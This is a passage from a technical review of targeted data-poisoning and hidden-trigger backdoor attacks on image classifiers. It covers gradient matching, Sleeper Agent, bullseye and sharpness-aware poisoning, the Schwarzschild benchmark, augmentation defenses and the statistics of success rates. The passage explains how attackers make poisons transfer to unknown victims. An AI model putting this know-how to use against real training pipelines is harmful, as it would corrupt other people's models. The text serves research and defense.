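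For each architecture, they trained three surrogates with dropout probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and used the same probabilities for crafting. The victims trained without dropout. The direct evidence that dropout helped is thin, just loss curves for a single frog image. On the victims, it lowered the loss of the collision attack and considerably lowered that of the polytope attack. Better evidence comes from the multi-layer bullseye attack of Aghakhani and colleagues, which gained 8.5 points when they averaged over three random dropout masks.

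The number of possible subnetworks grows exponentially with the size of the network, but they are less varied than that number suggests because they all share one set of trained parameters. Their errors are probably highly correlated, and no pattern of switched-off neurons will make a ResNet compute what a GoogLeNet does.

Random augmentation is another part of the victim's training that an attacker can sample. The victim's crops and flips can spoil poisons crafted without them, so Geiping and colleagues apply the same operations during crafting. A gradient-based search still works because, once the program has randomly chosen a crop or flip, the attacker can compute how the original poison's pixels affect his loss without differentiating with respect to the choice itself.

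For any particular choice $t$, each pixel of the augmented image is a fixed weighted sum of pixels in the original, so the whole operation amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix $A_t$. If $x'=A_tx$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\mathcal B=A_t^{\top}\nabla_{x'}\mathcal B,$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the gradient-matching objective. In the case of a flip, the matrix swaps left and right, and its transpose swaps the gradient back. If the crop moves a ship three pixels to the left, the gradient at each position in the new image belongs to the original pixel three places to the right. Pixels that have fallen outside the frame get no gradient at that step. When a position falls between pixels, the program blends the neighboring values. A sideways shift of a quarter of a pixel, for instance, takes three quarters of its value from one pixel and one quarter from the next, and the gradient flows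 back in the same proportions.

Geiping and colleagues draw a new shift, crop and possible flip for every poison at each of 250 steps, so the search lowers the average loss over many augmented versions of the poisons. This let one surrogate reach 91.25 percent against victims that augmented their data.

For comparison, eight surrogates without augmentation in crafting reached 78.75 percent. The table lists this result under victims trained without augmentation, but that is probably a misprint, because a single surrogate succeeded every time against such victims, and Geiping and colleagues present the eight surrogates as a protection against augmentation. With only ten targets, the two rates have standard errors of about 6 and 12 points, which are too large to tell which method is better. The results do suggest that augmentation in crafting can replace a large ensemble with a fraction of the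 computation, at least when the victim has the surrogate's architecture.

### Retraining the surrogate on the poisons

Unlike test images in ordinary machine learning, which stay the same whatever classifier is trained, victims change with the poisons because they train on them. Gradient matching holds the surrogate's parameters at the values it reached on clean data. A victim that has trained on the altered ships for several epochs has different parameters, and once it classifies those ships confidently, the gradients from those ships become small. The clean surrogate gives the attacker no information about this stage.

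The attacker can correct this by periodically retraining the surrogate on data that include the current poisons, then continuing to adjust the pixels on the retrained network. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) combined retraining with gradient matching and a selection of which images to alter. It is a hidden-trigger backdoor attack, meaning that the trigger patch never appears in the training data. Souri and colleagues report that it was the first such attack to work on networks trained from scratch, and that it also worked in black-box settings. Because the attack has two other main components, we can't tell from its overall success how much the retraining contributed.

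Retraining can be slow. The backdoor attack that He and colleagues built on Sleeper Agent retrains the surrogate at regular intervals and took 4,031 seconds with one surrogate. Their targeted attack, which does not retrain, took 157 seconds. The attacks differ in other ways too, so retraining may not account for the whole difference.

### Searching harder on the same surrogate

Some poisons are weak even against the attacker's own surrogate because the search for pixel values can stop in a poor local minimum. Which minimum it reaches depends on where it starts, so Geiping and colleagues run the search eight times from random starting perturbations and keep the poisons with the lowest alignment loss.

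Stopping the search early can make poisons much less effective. Cutting each run from 250 steps to 50 lowered success on new ResNet-18 victims from 91.25 to 40 percent. The choice of loss for the target mattered less. Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which measures how far the intended class trails the highest-scoring other class, lowered success to 77.5 percent, although that loss had helped MetaPoison. With only ten targets, this drop could be due to chance.

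Additional restarts raised success for a single surrogate, and larger ensembles needed more restarts to do well, presumably because poisons that must work on several networks at once are harder to find. The victims' accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92 percent across the tested combinations of surrogates and restarts, so the stronger search did not make the attack easier to notice.

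All these victims had the same architecture as the surrogate. Restarts should help much less against a different one, because the attacker ranks his runs by their loss on the surrogate. Suppose that this loss follows a bell curve across runs. The best of eight runs will on average lie 1.42 standard deviations below the mean. If the surrogate's loss and the victim's have a correlation of $c$ across runs, the expected improvement on the victim is

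$$1.42\,c$$

of the victim's own standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the victim's loss falls by 1.28 standard deviations, but with a correlation of 0.2, it falls by only 0.28. Doubling the number of restarts to 16 would then add just 0.07.

Restarts therefore help with a poor search but not with a poor surrogate. If all eight sets of poisons rely on patterns that only a ResNet-18 picks up, the set that works best on a ResNet-18 may be useless on a VGG11. An attacker could choose better by scoring the finished sets on a network he didn't use for crafting, much as people who train classifiers use validation data.

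### Poisons that survive a change of parameters

The attack of He and colleagues takes a different approach to the unknown victim. They consider all the networks that a victim might end up with after fitting the poisoned data, and try to make the poisons work on the least favorable one:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta,\Delta)\le\tau.$$

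The constraint allows every set of parameters whose training loss on the poisoned data is at most $\tau$. Among these, the inner maximization finds the network least likely to label the frog "ship", and the outer minimization changes the poisons to lower the attacker's loss on that network. If that network labels the frog "ship", so does every other network that meets the constraint.

Nobody can search through all these networks, so He and colleagues replace them with a small region around one trained network $\theta^{*}$:

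$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le r}\ \mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(\theta^{*}(\Delta)+v\big).$$

The vector $v$ is a change to the parameters and $r$ is its maximum length. A network this close to $\theta^{*}$ probably still fits the training data. If $h$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss at $\theta^{*}$, the most harmful change goes straight up that gradient, and to first order the maximum is

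$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^{*})+r\lVert h\rVert,\qquad\text{reached at}\quad \hat v=r\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The objective penalizes steepness. Suppose one set of poisons gives a loss of 0.1 with a gradient of length 10, and another gives a loss of 0.3 with a gradient of length 1. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate prefers the first set. But the worst losses within a radius of 0.05 are 0.6 for the first set and 0.35 for the second, so the second is the better choice. The method takes its name from the sharpness of the loss surface, which researchers have mostly studied to explain why some networks generalize better than others.

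The researchers ran a cruder version. In the targeted attack, they start from a surrogate trained on clean data, compute $\hat v$ once and take the attacker's gradient at the shifted parameters. They then adjust the poisons until their training gradient, still computed at the original parameters, points in the same direction. The shift does not depend on the poisons, and the researchers never search for a new worst network as the poisons change. The attack therefore takes hardly more compute than ordinary gradient matching, but the min-max formula can't fully explain why it works.

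The poisons were crafted on a ResNet-18 with a one percent poisoning budget and a perturbation bound of 16/255. They were then tested on four architectures, including a pre-trained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Victim | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware version |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% |
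| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 41.5% |

(Gradient matching does worse here than the roughly 90 percent that its inventors reported, which He and colleagues attribute to training their victims for 160 epochs instead of 40.)

The sharpness-aware version gained between 4.7 and 7 points on every architecture. It also gained under each of five training methods, including a different optimizer and two additional forms of augmentation. He and colleagues give no standard errors for these tests, but in their main comparison each rate had a standard error of about 3.5 points. Any single gain of this size could therefore be chance, but the consistency of the gains suggests a real effect.

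The new poisons are stronger on every architecture tested, but they do not clearly transfer better between architectures. On VGG11, ordinary gradient matching and the sharpness-aware version both kept 59 percent of the success they had on ResNet-18. On MobileNetV2, both kept 94 percent. This is unsurprising, because every network in the search region is a ResNet-18. He and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not explicitly cover other architectures.

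Its largest gains came in harder tests on new networks with the surrogate's architecture. With a tighter bound of 8/255, success rose from 35.4 to 48.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 62.1 to 86.8 percent on CIFAR-100. Poisons barely work under this bound, so a modest improvement can turn many failures into successes.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Its method also replaces the fixed surrogate with an approximate worst-case model, but it repeats this step during crafting, which is closer to the min-max formula. According to the paper, improving the attack on the worst model also helps it work on other victims.

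Minimizing the attacker's worst-case loss across possible victims does not always maximize the number of victims fooled. Suppose an attack succeeds when the attacker's loss is below 2, and there are three possible victims. One set of poisons gives losses of 1, 1 and 4, and another gives 3, 3 and 3. Minimizing the worst-case loss selects the second set, which fools none of them, over the first, which fools two. An attacker who wants to succeed as often as possible should care about the share of victims fooled, since the worst victim may be one that the attacker cannot fool anyway.

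A small radius limits this danger because even the worst network nearby is still similar to the others. He and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 76.5 percent with a radius of 0.01 to 80.4 percent with 0.05 and 82.1 percent with 0.1. It then fell to 77.5 percent with 0.2 and to 69.3 percent with 0.5, below the rate for gradient matching alone.

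## Controlled tests under ordinary training conditions

Researchers who invent a poisoning attack usually choose the victims for their own tests. Their choices differ so much that a higher success rate may reflect an easier victim rather than a better attack. For a benchmark released in 2020 and published in 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks in their original settings and then changed one factor at a time. Each main success rate comes from 100 trials with random targets and classes, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

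Two of the attacks are feature collision and convex polytope. The other two are backdoors, which are useful here because they react differently to the same changes. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters training images to make them harder for a network to classify, then adds a small patch that the network can more easily use to identify their class. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker keeps the patch out of the training data and gives the poisons nearly the same features as patched photographs.

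In the original settings, three of the four victim models start from the same network that the attacker used. In the collision attack, the owner fine-tunes all layers of a small AlexNet, an older image network. In the polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the owners train only the last layer, of a ResNet-18 and another AlexNet respectively. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker crafts the poisons on an ordinary ResNet-18, while the owner trains a narrow ResNet from scratch.

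| Setting | Collision | Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalization, augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Black-box victim | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Separate pre-training data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

Two entries repeat the original result, because the polytope victim was already a ResNet-18 and the clean-label victim already had a different architecture from the surrogate. (An early version of the paper lists 59 percent for the original hidden-trigger attack, but the published tables measure nearly all its losses from 69.)

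### The training recipe

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that augmentation greatly weakens all four attacks and that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are much harder to poison. The second row of the table combines both changes with normalization, which shifts and rescales pixel values before they enter the network.

The training details in the appendix partly separate the effects of normalization, augmentation and the optimizer. The hidden-trigger victim model already used normalization and SGD in the original setting, so augmentation alone explains the fall in attack success from 69 to 11 percent. The clean-label victim model already used SGD, so the optimizer cannot explain that attack's fall from 86 to 1 percent.

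The evidence against the optimizer is weaker. The original collision and polytope attacks faced networks trained with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter. When the researchers kept Adam and added normalization and augmentation, collision succeeded 42 percent of the time and polytope 37 percent. Replacing Adam with SGD raised collision to 51 percent, which could be chance, and lowered polytope to 12 percent. SGD therefore seems to have protected against only one of the two attacks. Even that is uncertain, because the appendix lists no ResNet-18 trained with Adam, so it is unclear how the two polytope tests differed. (The main text gives 19.09 percent instead of 12, a figure that 100 trials cannot produce.)

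When the AlexNet in the collision test was switched to SGD, its learning-rate schedule also changed, and no test varied the schedule alone. Gradient matching offers some indirect evidence about the schedule's effect, since He and colleagues attributed its lower success in their tests to longer training. The extra epochs may give the clean data more time to undo the poisons' effect, but other differences between the two research groups' tests could also have contributed.

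For the three fine-tuning attacks, these losses probably occurred because the researchers' changes to pre-training made the network harder to poison, not because the poisons failed to transfer. The attacker apparently still crafted his poisons on that same network, so he knew the victim's features as well as before.

One reason may be that augmentation makes a network generalize better. With normalization in both cases, augmentation raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87 to 95 percent. A target that the network classifies more reliably should be harder to move into another class, which would fit the finding of Xu and colleagues that consistently classified targets resist poisoning. But better generalization can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues found that, among different architectures with frozen features, the networks that generalized better were more vulnerable.

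The clean-label backdoor is a different case because its victim trains from scratch and augments the poisoned images themselves. The trigger is a three-by-three-pixel patch in the lower right corner. A flip moves it to the lower left, and a crop can shift it or cut it off, while the attacker's test image still has it in the original place. This probably weakens the link between the patch and the class. The link also seems to depend on the patch's pattern, since success fell from 86 to 2 percent when the researchers used a different pattern of the same size.

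### The architecture

Collision succeeded 4 percent of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 92 percent against AlexNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not say which network the attacker used to craft the poisons, so it is unclear whether the low rate against ResNet-18 is a failure of transfer.

The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 2 percent of the time in the black-box test, where the attacker crafted the poisons on an AlexNet and the victim was a ResNet-18. In the ResNet-18 test, the victim was also a ResNet-18, but the attack succeeded 18 percent of the time. The attacker may have crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18 in that test, which would explain the higher rate.

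If so, the collision attack's success rate fell 88 points even against a network that the attacker knew, so transfer did not cause the drop. The attack succeeded only 4 percent of the time whether or not the attacker knew the network. ResNet-18 may resist collision poisons when the owner trains all layers. The attack may also have been badly tuned for this network, because the researchers kept the original settings, which suited AlexNet.

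The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell 51 points, to 18 percent, when the architecture changed to ResNet-18 and the attacker knew it. It fell another 16 points, to 2 percent, when the attacker didn't know the architecture and crafted the poisons on the wrong surrogate. The second drop is smaller in points, but it eliminated eight-ninths of the success achievable on ResNet-18.

Polytope's success rate fell from 88 percent on ResNet-18 to 16 percent on an unknown MobileNetV2. The poisons may have transferred badly, or MobileNetV2 may be hard to poison. These two causes can't be separated because the researchers did not craft polytope poisons on MobileNetV2 itself in this setting.

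Changing the architecture had little effect on the clean-label backdoor. It succeeded 86 percent of the time on the narrow ResNet and 80 percent on the ordinary one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is a mild test, since both victims are ResNets. But the backdoor succeeded only 1 percent of the time under a new training recipe, so an attack that survives a change of network can still fail because the owner flips and crops the images.

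### New data and new photographs

In three of the original settings, the owner fine-tunes the victim network on images from its earlier training. In practice, people usually fine-tune a network for a new task. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore pre-trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which has different classes.

Every attack except polytope did worse than in its original setting. This comparison is misleading for collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, because their original victims were AlexNets and the test changed the architecture too. A better comparison is with the ResNet-18 victims trained on CIFAR-10. Against that baseline, success rises from 4 to 16 percent for collision, from 88 to 100 percent for polytope and from 18 to 25 percent for the hidden-trigger backdoor, although the last increase could be chance. Only the clean-label backdoor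 fell, from 80 to 2 percent, and its inventors designed it for victims trained from scratch.

Pre-training on a separate dataset therefore seems to make a fine-tuned network easier to poison. This is probably because a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 has already learned to distinguish frogs from ships, so its features separate the target from the attacker's intended class, while a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 hasn't learned that distinction.

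Augmentation during pre-training evidently protects a network only in some circumstances. Polytope succeeded in every trial against networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 with normalization, augmentation and SGD, but in only 12 percent of trials against networks pre-trained the same way on CIFAR-10.

The researchers also tightened the perturbation bound to 8/255 in the original settings. Collision's success rate fell to 7 percent and the clean-label backdoor's to 10 percent. They report that every attack became significantly less effective, but polytope's drop from 88 to 80 percent and the hidden-trigger backdoor's ten-point drop could be chance. The appendix is inconsistent about whether the hidden-trigger backdoor's original bound was already 8/255.

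Next, the researchers tested the attacks on a slightly different picture of the target. They had no second photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they mirrored the target image after the attacker had finished making the poisons. The collision attack succeeded 7 percent of the time and the polytope attack 40 percent, even though the attacker knew the network. However, the victim networks had been trained without mirrored images. Training with random flips would probably give the two versions more similar features, and the poisons might then work more often.

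The percentage of poisoned images was also a poor measure of the attacker's budget. The researchers kept it at one percent and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images.

| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 500 poisons in 50,000 images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Collision | 46% | 78% |
| Polytope | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 53% |

Most of these rates come from about 50 trials, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The polytope attack looks like the best one with a small training set and the worst with a large one. Two papers that both report a one percent budget may therefore have run quite different tests.

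### The standardized benchmark

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them under the same conditions, with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a one percent poisoning budget on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning test uses the same setup as their ensemble test, with features frozen after pre-training on CIFAR-100. The attacker receives one ResNet-18 and alters 25 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

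When the victim used the attacker's own network, the bullseye attack succeeded 85 percent of the time, polytope 24 percent and collision 16 percent. When the victim used a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, the rates fell to 8.5, 4.5 and 3.5 percent, respectively.

This drop could come from the new architecture or the new seed, since both changed. Aghakhani and colleagues, who invented the bullseye attack, took the benchmark creators' shared poisons and tested them on additional networks, including a second ResNet-18 with different parameters.

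| Victim's feature extractor | Collision | Polytope | Bullseye |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| A second ResNet-18 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| ResNet-34 | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VGG11 | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

(The white-box rates for collision and polytope differ from those in the benchmark paper but match those on its public page.)

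Bullseye's success rate fell from 85 to 10 percent when the victim was a second network with the same architecture. The two ResNet-18s should be about equally easy to poison when the attacker knows them, so nearly all of this loss is a failure of transfer. On unfamiliar architectures, the rate fell by at most another four points, which could be chance. Architecture may still matter, because a rate of 10 percent has little room to fall. But an attacker with one surrogate can fail almost completely even after guessing the architecture correctly.

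Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the poisons. Clean networks fine-tuned on these 2,500 images misclassify 20 to 25 percent of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2 to 3 percent of random targets would be classified as the intended class without any attack. Rates of 3.5 or 4.5 percent are therefore little evidence that an attack worked.

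An early version of the benchmark also tested victims that fine-tune all their layers. Polytope succeeded 17 percent of the time on the attacker's own network, 7 percent on the second ResNet-18 and 4.5 percent on the other architectures. Collision succeeded between 3 and 4 percent of the time in all three cases, so its rate on the attacker's own network was already too low to fall much.

When victim models were trained from scratch for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, including 500 poisons, gradient matching averaged a 26 percent success rate across three architectures, while every other attack averaged under 3 percent. Low rates are expected for the collision, polytope and bullseye attacks because they target features that do not exist before training begins. The clean-label backdoor was designed for training from scratch, but it averaged only 1 percent with augmentation and the tighter bound.

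On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, bullseye succeeded 44 percent of the time against a VGG16 trained from scratch, compared with 32 percent for gradient matching. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the difference has a standard error of nearly 14 points and does not show which attack is better. But the gap between bullseye's 44 percent here and its 2 percent on CIFAR-10 is much too large to be chance.

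Aghakhani and colleagues take their TinyImageNet result as a sign that their poisons can survive training from scratch when images have more pixels. Larger images do leave more room to hide changes, but the share of the class that is poisoned may matter more. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so 250 poisons from one class make up half of it, whereas the 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 make up a tenth of their class. When half a class is altered, the network has to learn what that class looks like largely from the poisons.

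With frozen features, the TinyImageNet results follow the same pattern as those on CIFAR-10. Bullseye succeeded in every trial on the attacker's own VGG16 and in 10.5 percent of trials on other architectures, while collision's success rate fell from 49 percent on VGG16 to 2 percent on the others. The public page gives 32 percent instead of 2, probably a misprint, since both the benchmark paper and Aghakhani and colleagues give 2.

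In June 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark page still listed only the six attacks from the published paper. Anyone who wants to add an attack has to post the poisoned datasets so that others can check the result. The list is a poor guide to the best attacks available because it omits even the mixed ensemble that Geiping and colleagues used to make gradient matching much more effective on VGG11.

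### Do published success rates overstate the threat?

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that impressive results in this field are largely a product of inconsistent experiments and that many attacks pose no practical threat. The rebuilt attacks worked in their original settings, so the earlier researchers had not reported false numbers, but the same success rates should not be expected on other victims. Collision reached 92 percent, well above the roughly 60 percent that Shafahi and colleagues gave for one of their end-to-end tasks. But its victims were AlexNets with a test accuracy of 74 percent, which few people would deploy.

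Polytope's fall from 88 to 16 percent is little guide to whether published claims hold up, because Zhu and colleagues never tested a white-box victim. Their success rates of around 50 percent were for networks the attacker had not seen, so the fair comparison is with the 4.5 percent that polytope achieved on unseen networks in the benchmark. The benchmark used a bound of 8/255 instead of 25.5/255, different pre-training data, and one surrogate instead of 18.

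The most serious objection to the conclusion is that the poisons were crafted on only one surrogate. Anyone who can craft poisons can easily train a few more networks, and ensembles greatly improved black-box success in the benchmark's own tests, though perhaps partly because they included the victims' architectures. The headline black-box rates therefore apply only to an attacker who skips the obvious step of using several surrogates.

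The tight bound is also open to dispute. Schwarzschild and colleagues borrowed it from research on adversarial examples, and it makes sense if a person will look at the images. But they argue for taking poisoning seriously because modern datasets are too large for anyone to inspect. An attacker who expects no inspection could use 16/255 or more. A visible perturbation would weaken the claim that the attack is clean-label, but the attack could still succeed.

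Larger poisoning budgets do help attackers, but the benchmark's budget may already be too generous. It lets an attacker control a tenth of a class, and the researchers' search of Google Images suggests that a real attacker would seldom control even that much, so the complaint that the budget is too small carries less weight.

Aghakhani and colleagues responded to the benchmark in their own paper. They note that it gives the attacker the parameters of only one network, whereas they had crafted poisons on 12 or 18, and that they had not designed bullseye for victims trained from scratch. They add that bullseye beat the next-best attack by more than 50 points in the white-box tests. These are fair objections to treating 8.5 percent as the attack's limit, but they do not change the result for an attacker who has one surrogate and whose victim trains from a new seed.

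The white-box result may be the most worrying number in the benchmark. Many owners freeze a public network that anyone can download, which gives the attacker the victim's exact features. In that situation, the bullseye attack succeeded 85 percent of the time, even under the benchmark's strict bound and modest budget. The conclusion that published rates overstate the threat therefore applies much less to these owners than to victims whose parameters the attacker cannot obtain.

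### Strong augmentation as a defense

If ordinary flips and crops can spoil an attack, heavier augmentation might work as a deliberate defense. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested this against gradient matching, using ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, a perturbation bound of 16/255 and a poison budget of one percent. The attack still succeeded 90 percent of the time against victims that used only random flips and crops.

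The stronger methods combine or damage images. Mixup blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The program draws $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each pair. With a one percent budget, a poison's partner is nearly always a clean image, so the blend keeps on average half the strength of the attacker's perturbation, or a quarter in the four-way version. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, while cutout blacks out a rectangle without changing the label. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, here with four cutouts, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

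Borgnia and colleagues expected these methods to help because a targeted attack has to bend the decision boundary around a single image. Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually between training images, which should remove such small bends. They also tested differentially private SGD, which clips gradients and adds random noise to them to limit any single image's influence.

The attacker does not know about the defense in the basic attack, but in the adaptive attack he trains his surrogate model with the same augmentation the victim uses.

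| Defense | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Private SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The table only partly supports the paper's title, which claims protection without a loss of accuracy. Mixup, CutMix and cutout each lowered accuracy by less than one point, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded at least 60 percent of the time against each of them. The two augmentations that stopped nearly all basic attacks lowered accuracy by between four and six points. They still compare well with the noisier version of private SGD, which lowered accuracy by more than ten points and let through twice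 as many adaptive attacks as MaxUp. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) later combined the two approaches by using augmentations that are themselves differentially private.

Borgnia and colleagues report 20 runs for each rate, which gives a standard error of about 10 points for rates in the middle of the range. The drop from 90 to 72 percent with mixup could therefore be chance, and so could CutMix's better result against the adaptive attacker than against the basic one. Some of the rates, such as 72 percent, cannot come from 20 yes-or-no outcomes, so the number of trained victims is uncertain.

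They explain the CutMix result by noting that the attacker cannot know where the rectangle will fall, whereas mixup always leaves the whole perturbation in the picture, only fainter. The difference was clearer against backdoors. When every image in a class carried the patch, mixup left the attack's success rate at 100 percent and CutMix cut it to 36 percent, probably because the rectangles often split or covered the patch. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85 to 94 percent, but mainly because a network that relies on the patch does badly on clean images. When a tenth of the class was patched, accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

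The adaptive attack in these tests could have been stronger. The attacker trained the surrogate with the victim's augmentation, but Borgnia and colleagues do not describe blending or cutting the poisons while optimizing their pixels. Geiping and colleagues had applied flips and crops during that optimization and recovered most of the success they had lost to augmentation. The same method might work against mixup, since a blend is as easy to differentiate through as a crop.

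## What a reported success rate measures

A published success rate of 50 percent could mean either that half of the targets always end up in the intended class and the others never do, or that each target ends up there in half of all training runs. In the first case, an attacker can count on some images and should give up on the rest. In the second, the attacker has an even chance with any image.

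Most published rates average over the target image, the two classes involved, the set of poisons and the victim's seed. Holding some of these fixed changes what the rate measures. Huang and colleagues trained 300 victims on one set of poisoned dogs, which measured how reliably those poisons work against one bird. Zhu and colleagues attacked 50 frogs with the same five ships, so their rate averages over frogs but covers only one pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew a new target, new classes and new base images for each trial, so their rate comes closest to measuring how often an arbitrary attack succeeds.

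They also checked how much the fixed class pairs in earlier papers had affected success rates. Collision succeeded 80 percent of the time with airplanes as targets and frogs as the intended class, compared with 92 percent for random pairs. Polytope succeeded 83 percent of the time with frogs and ships and 88 percent with random pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Both attacks did worse on the original pairs, so the earlier researchers had evidently not picked easy classes.

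### More targets or more retraining

Let $p_i$ be the share of all possible training runs in which attack $i$ succeeds, where an attack consists of one target, one intended class and one set of poisons. An experimenter picks $T$ attacks at random, trains $R$ victims on each and averages the results. Her average for a single attack has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/R$ around $p_i$, and the $p_i$ themselves differ. The variance of the overall rate is therefore

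$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{T}+\frac{\mathbb E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{TR}.$$

Retraining shrinks only the second term. If an experimenter trains a thousand victim models on each of ten targets, she will learn a great deal about those ten but still little about targets in general.

With one victim per target, the two terms add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/T$, the usual formula for independent yes-or-no trials, where $\bar p$ is the true average. At a rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 trials, 7 for 50 and 5 for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the original collision paper used 30 trials per experiment, the original polytope paper used 50, and the original hidden-trigger backdoor paper used only 10 on CIFAR-10.

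Results from Geiping and colleagues show how much the first term can matter. They tested gradient matching on ten random targets with eight victims each, and it succeeded 32.5 percent of the time against augmentation that the attacker had not accounted for. Treating the 80 victims as independent trials would give a standard error of about 5 points, but they correctly computed it from the ten per-target averages and got 12.27 points. Their figures imply a variance of roughly 0.139 between targets and an average $p_i(1-p_i)$ of roughly 0.096. The table uses these values to compare other ways of allocating the same 80 training runs, and adds a case with unlimited retraining.

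| Targets | Victims per target | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 4 | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 2 | 6.8 points |
| 80 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | No limit | 11.8 points |

Unlimited retraining on the same ten targets would have gained half a point. Using 80 targets would have more than halved the error, but each new target also needs its own poisons. If crafting them costs $c$ times as much as training a victim, the most efficient number of victims per target is

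$$R=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}}.$$

With the variances above, one victim per target is best when crafting the poisons takes about as much compute as training a victim. MetaPoison needs almost 8,900 epochs to craft one set of poisons, about as many as training 220 victims for 40 epochs each, so the formula gives about 12 victims per target. Repeated training therefore made more sense for MetaPoison than it does for attacks that need less compute. Separating the two kinds of variation also requires at least two victims per target.

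A standard error computed from the spread of the results is zero when every trial has the same outcome, even though the true rate is still uncertain. Geiping and colleagues list one rate as 100 percent with an error of zero because the attack succeeded on all ten targets every time. But if the attack always failed on one in ten possible targets, a random sample of ten would still include none of those targets 35 percent of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the error as if the rate were 50 percent whenever there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures.

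Both groups reuse the same targets for every attack they compare. This makes the comparison more precise, because every attack faces the same hard targets, but it doesn't make any single rate more precise. It also creates a risk that researchers will tune their attacks to those targets. Geiping and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate set of targets and encourage others to draw new ones.

### How unequal the targets are

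In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the variation between attacks on a much larger scale. (The 2026 revision is titled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*) They took the first 100 airplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to try to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. For each of the 900 attacks, they trained eight victim models, each starting from new random values.

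The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but few attacks had a rate near it. In 58.67 percent of attacks, all eight victims made the intended error, and in 17.44 percent, at most three did. If every attack had the same 78.94 percent chance of succeeding on each victim, about 15 percent of attacks would succeed on all eight and only about 1 percent would succeed on three or fewer. Chance in the victims' training therefore cannot explain the spread.

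Some of the spread may come from the poisons rather than the targets, since the search for a poison's pixel values can go well or badly. Huang and colleagues found hardly any difference between six sets of poisons crafted for the same bird image. This suggests that the poisons contribute little to the spread, but a single target is weak evidence.

The success rate also depends on the intended class. In a larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 100 test images of each class, attacks on ship images succeeded 93 percent of the time on average with the best intended class and 67 percent with the worst. The corresponding averages were 74 and 57 percent for airplanes, and 99 and 92 percent for cats. Picking the best and worst of nine classes after the fact exaggerates these gaps a little, but with 100 targets behind each average, a gap of 26 points is too large to be chance.

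### Steady and unsteady targets

Xu and colleagues suspected that images which are easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure how easy an image is, they train clean networks and check after every epoch whether the network gives the image its correct label. With $M$ networks and $N$ epochs, the score is

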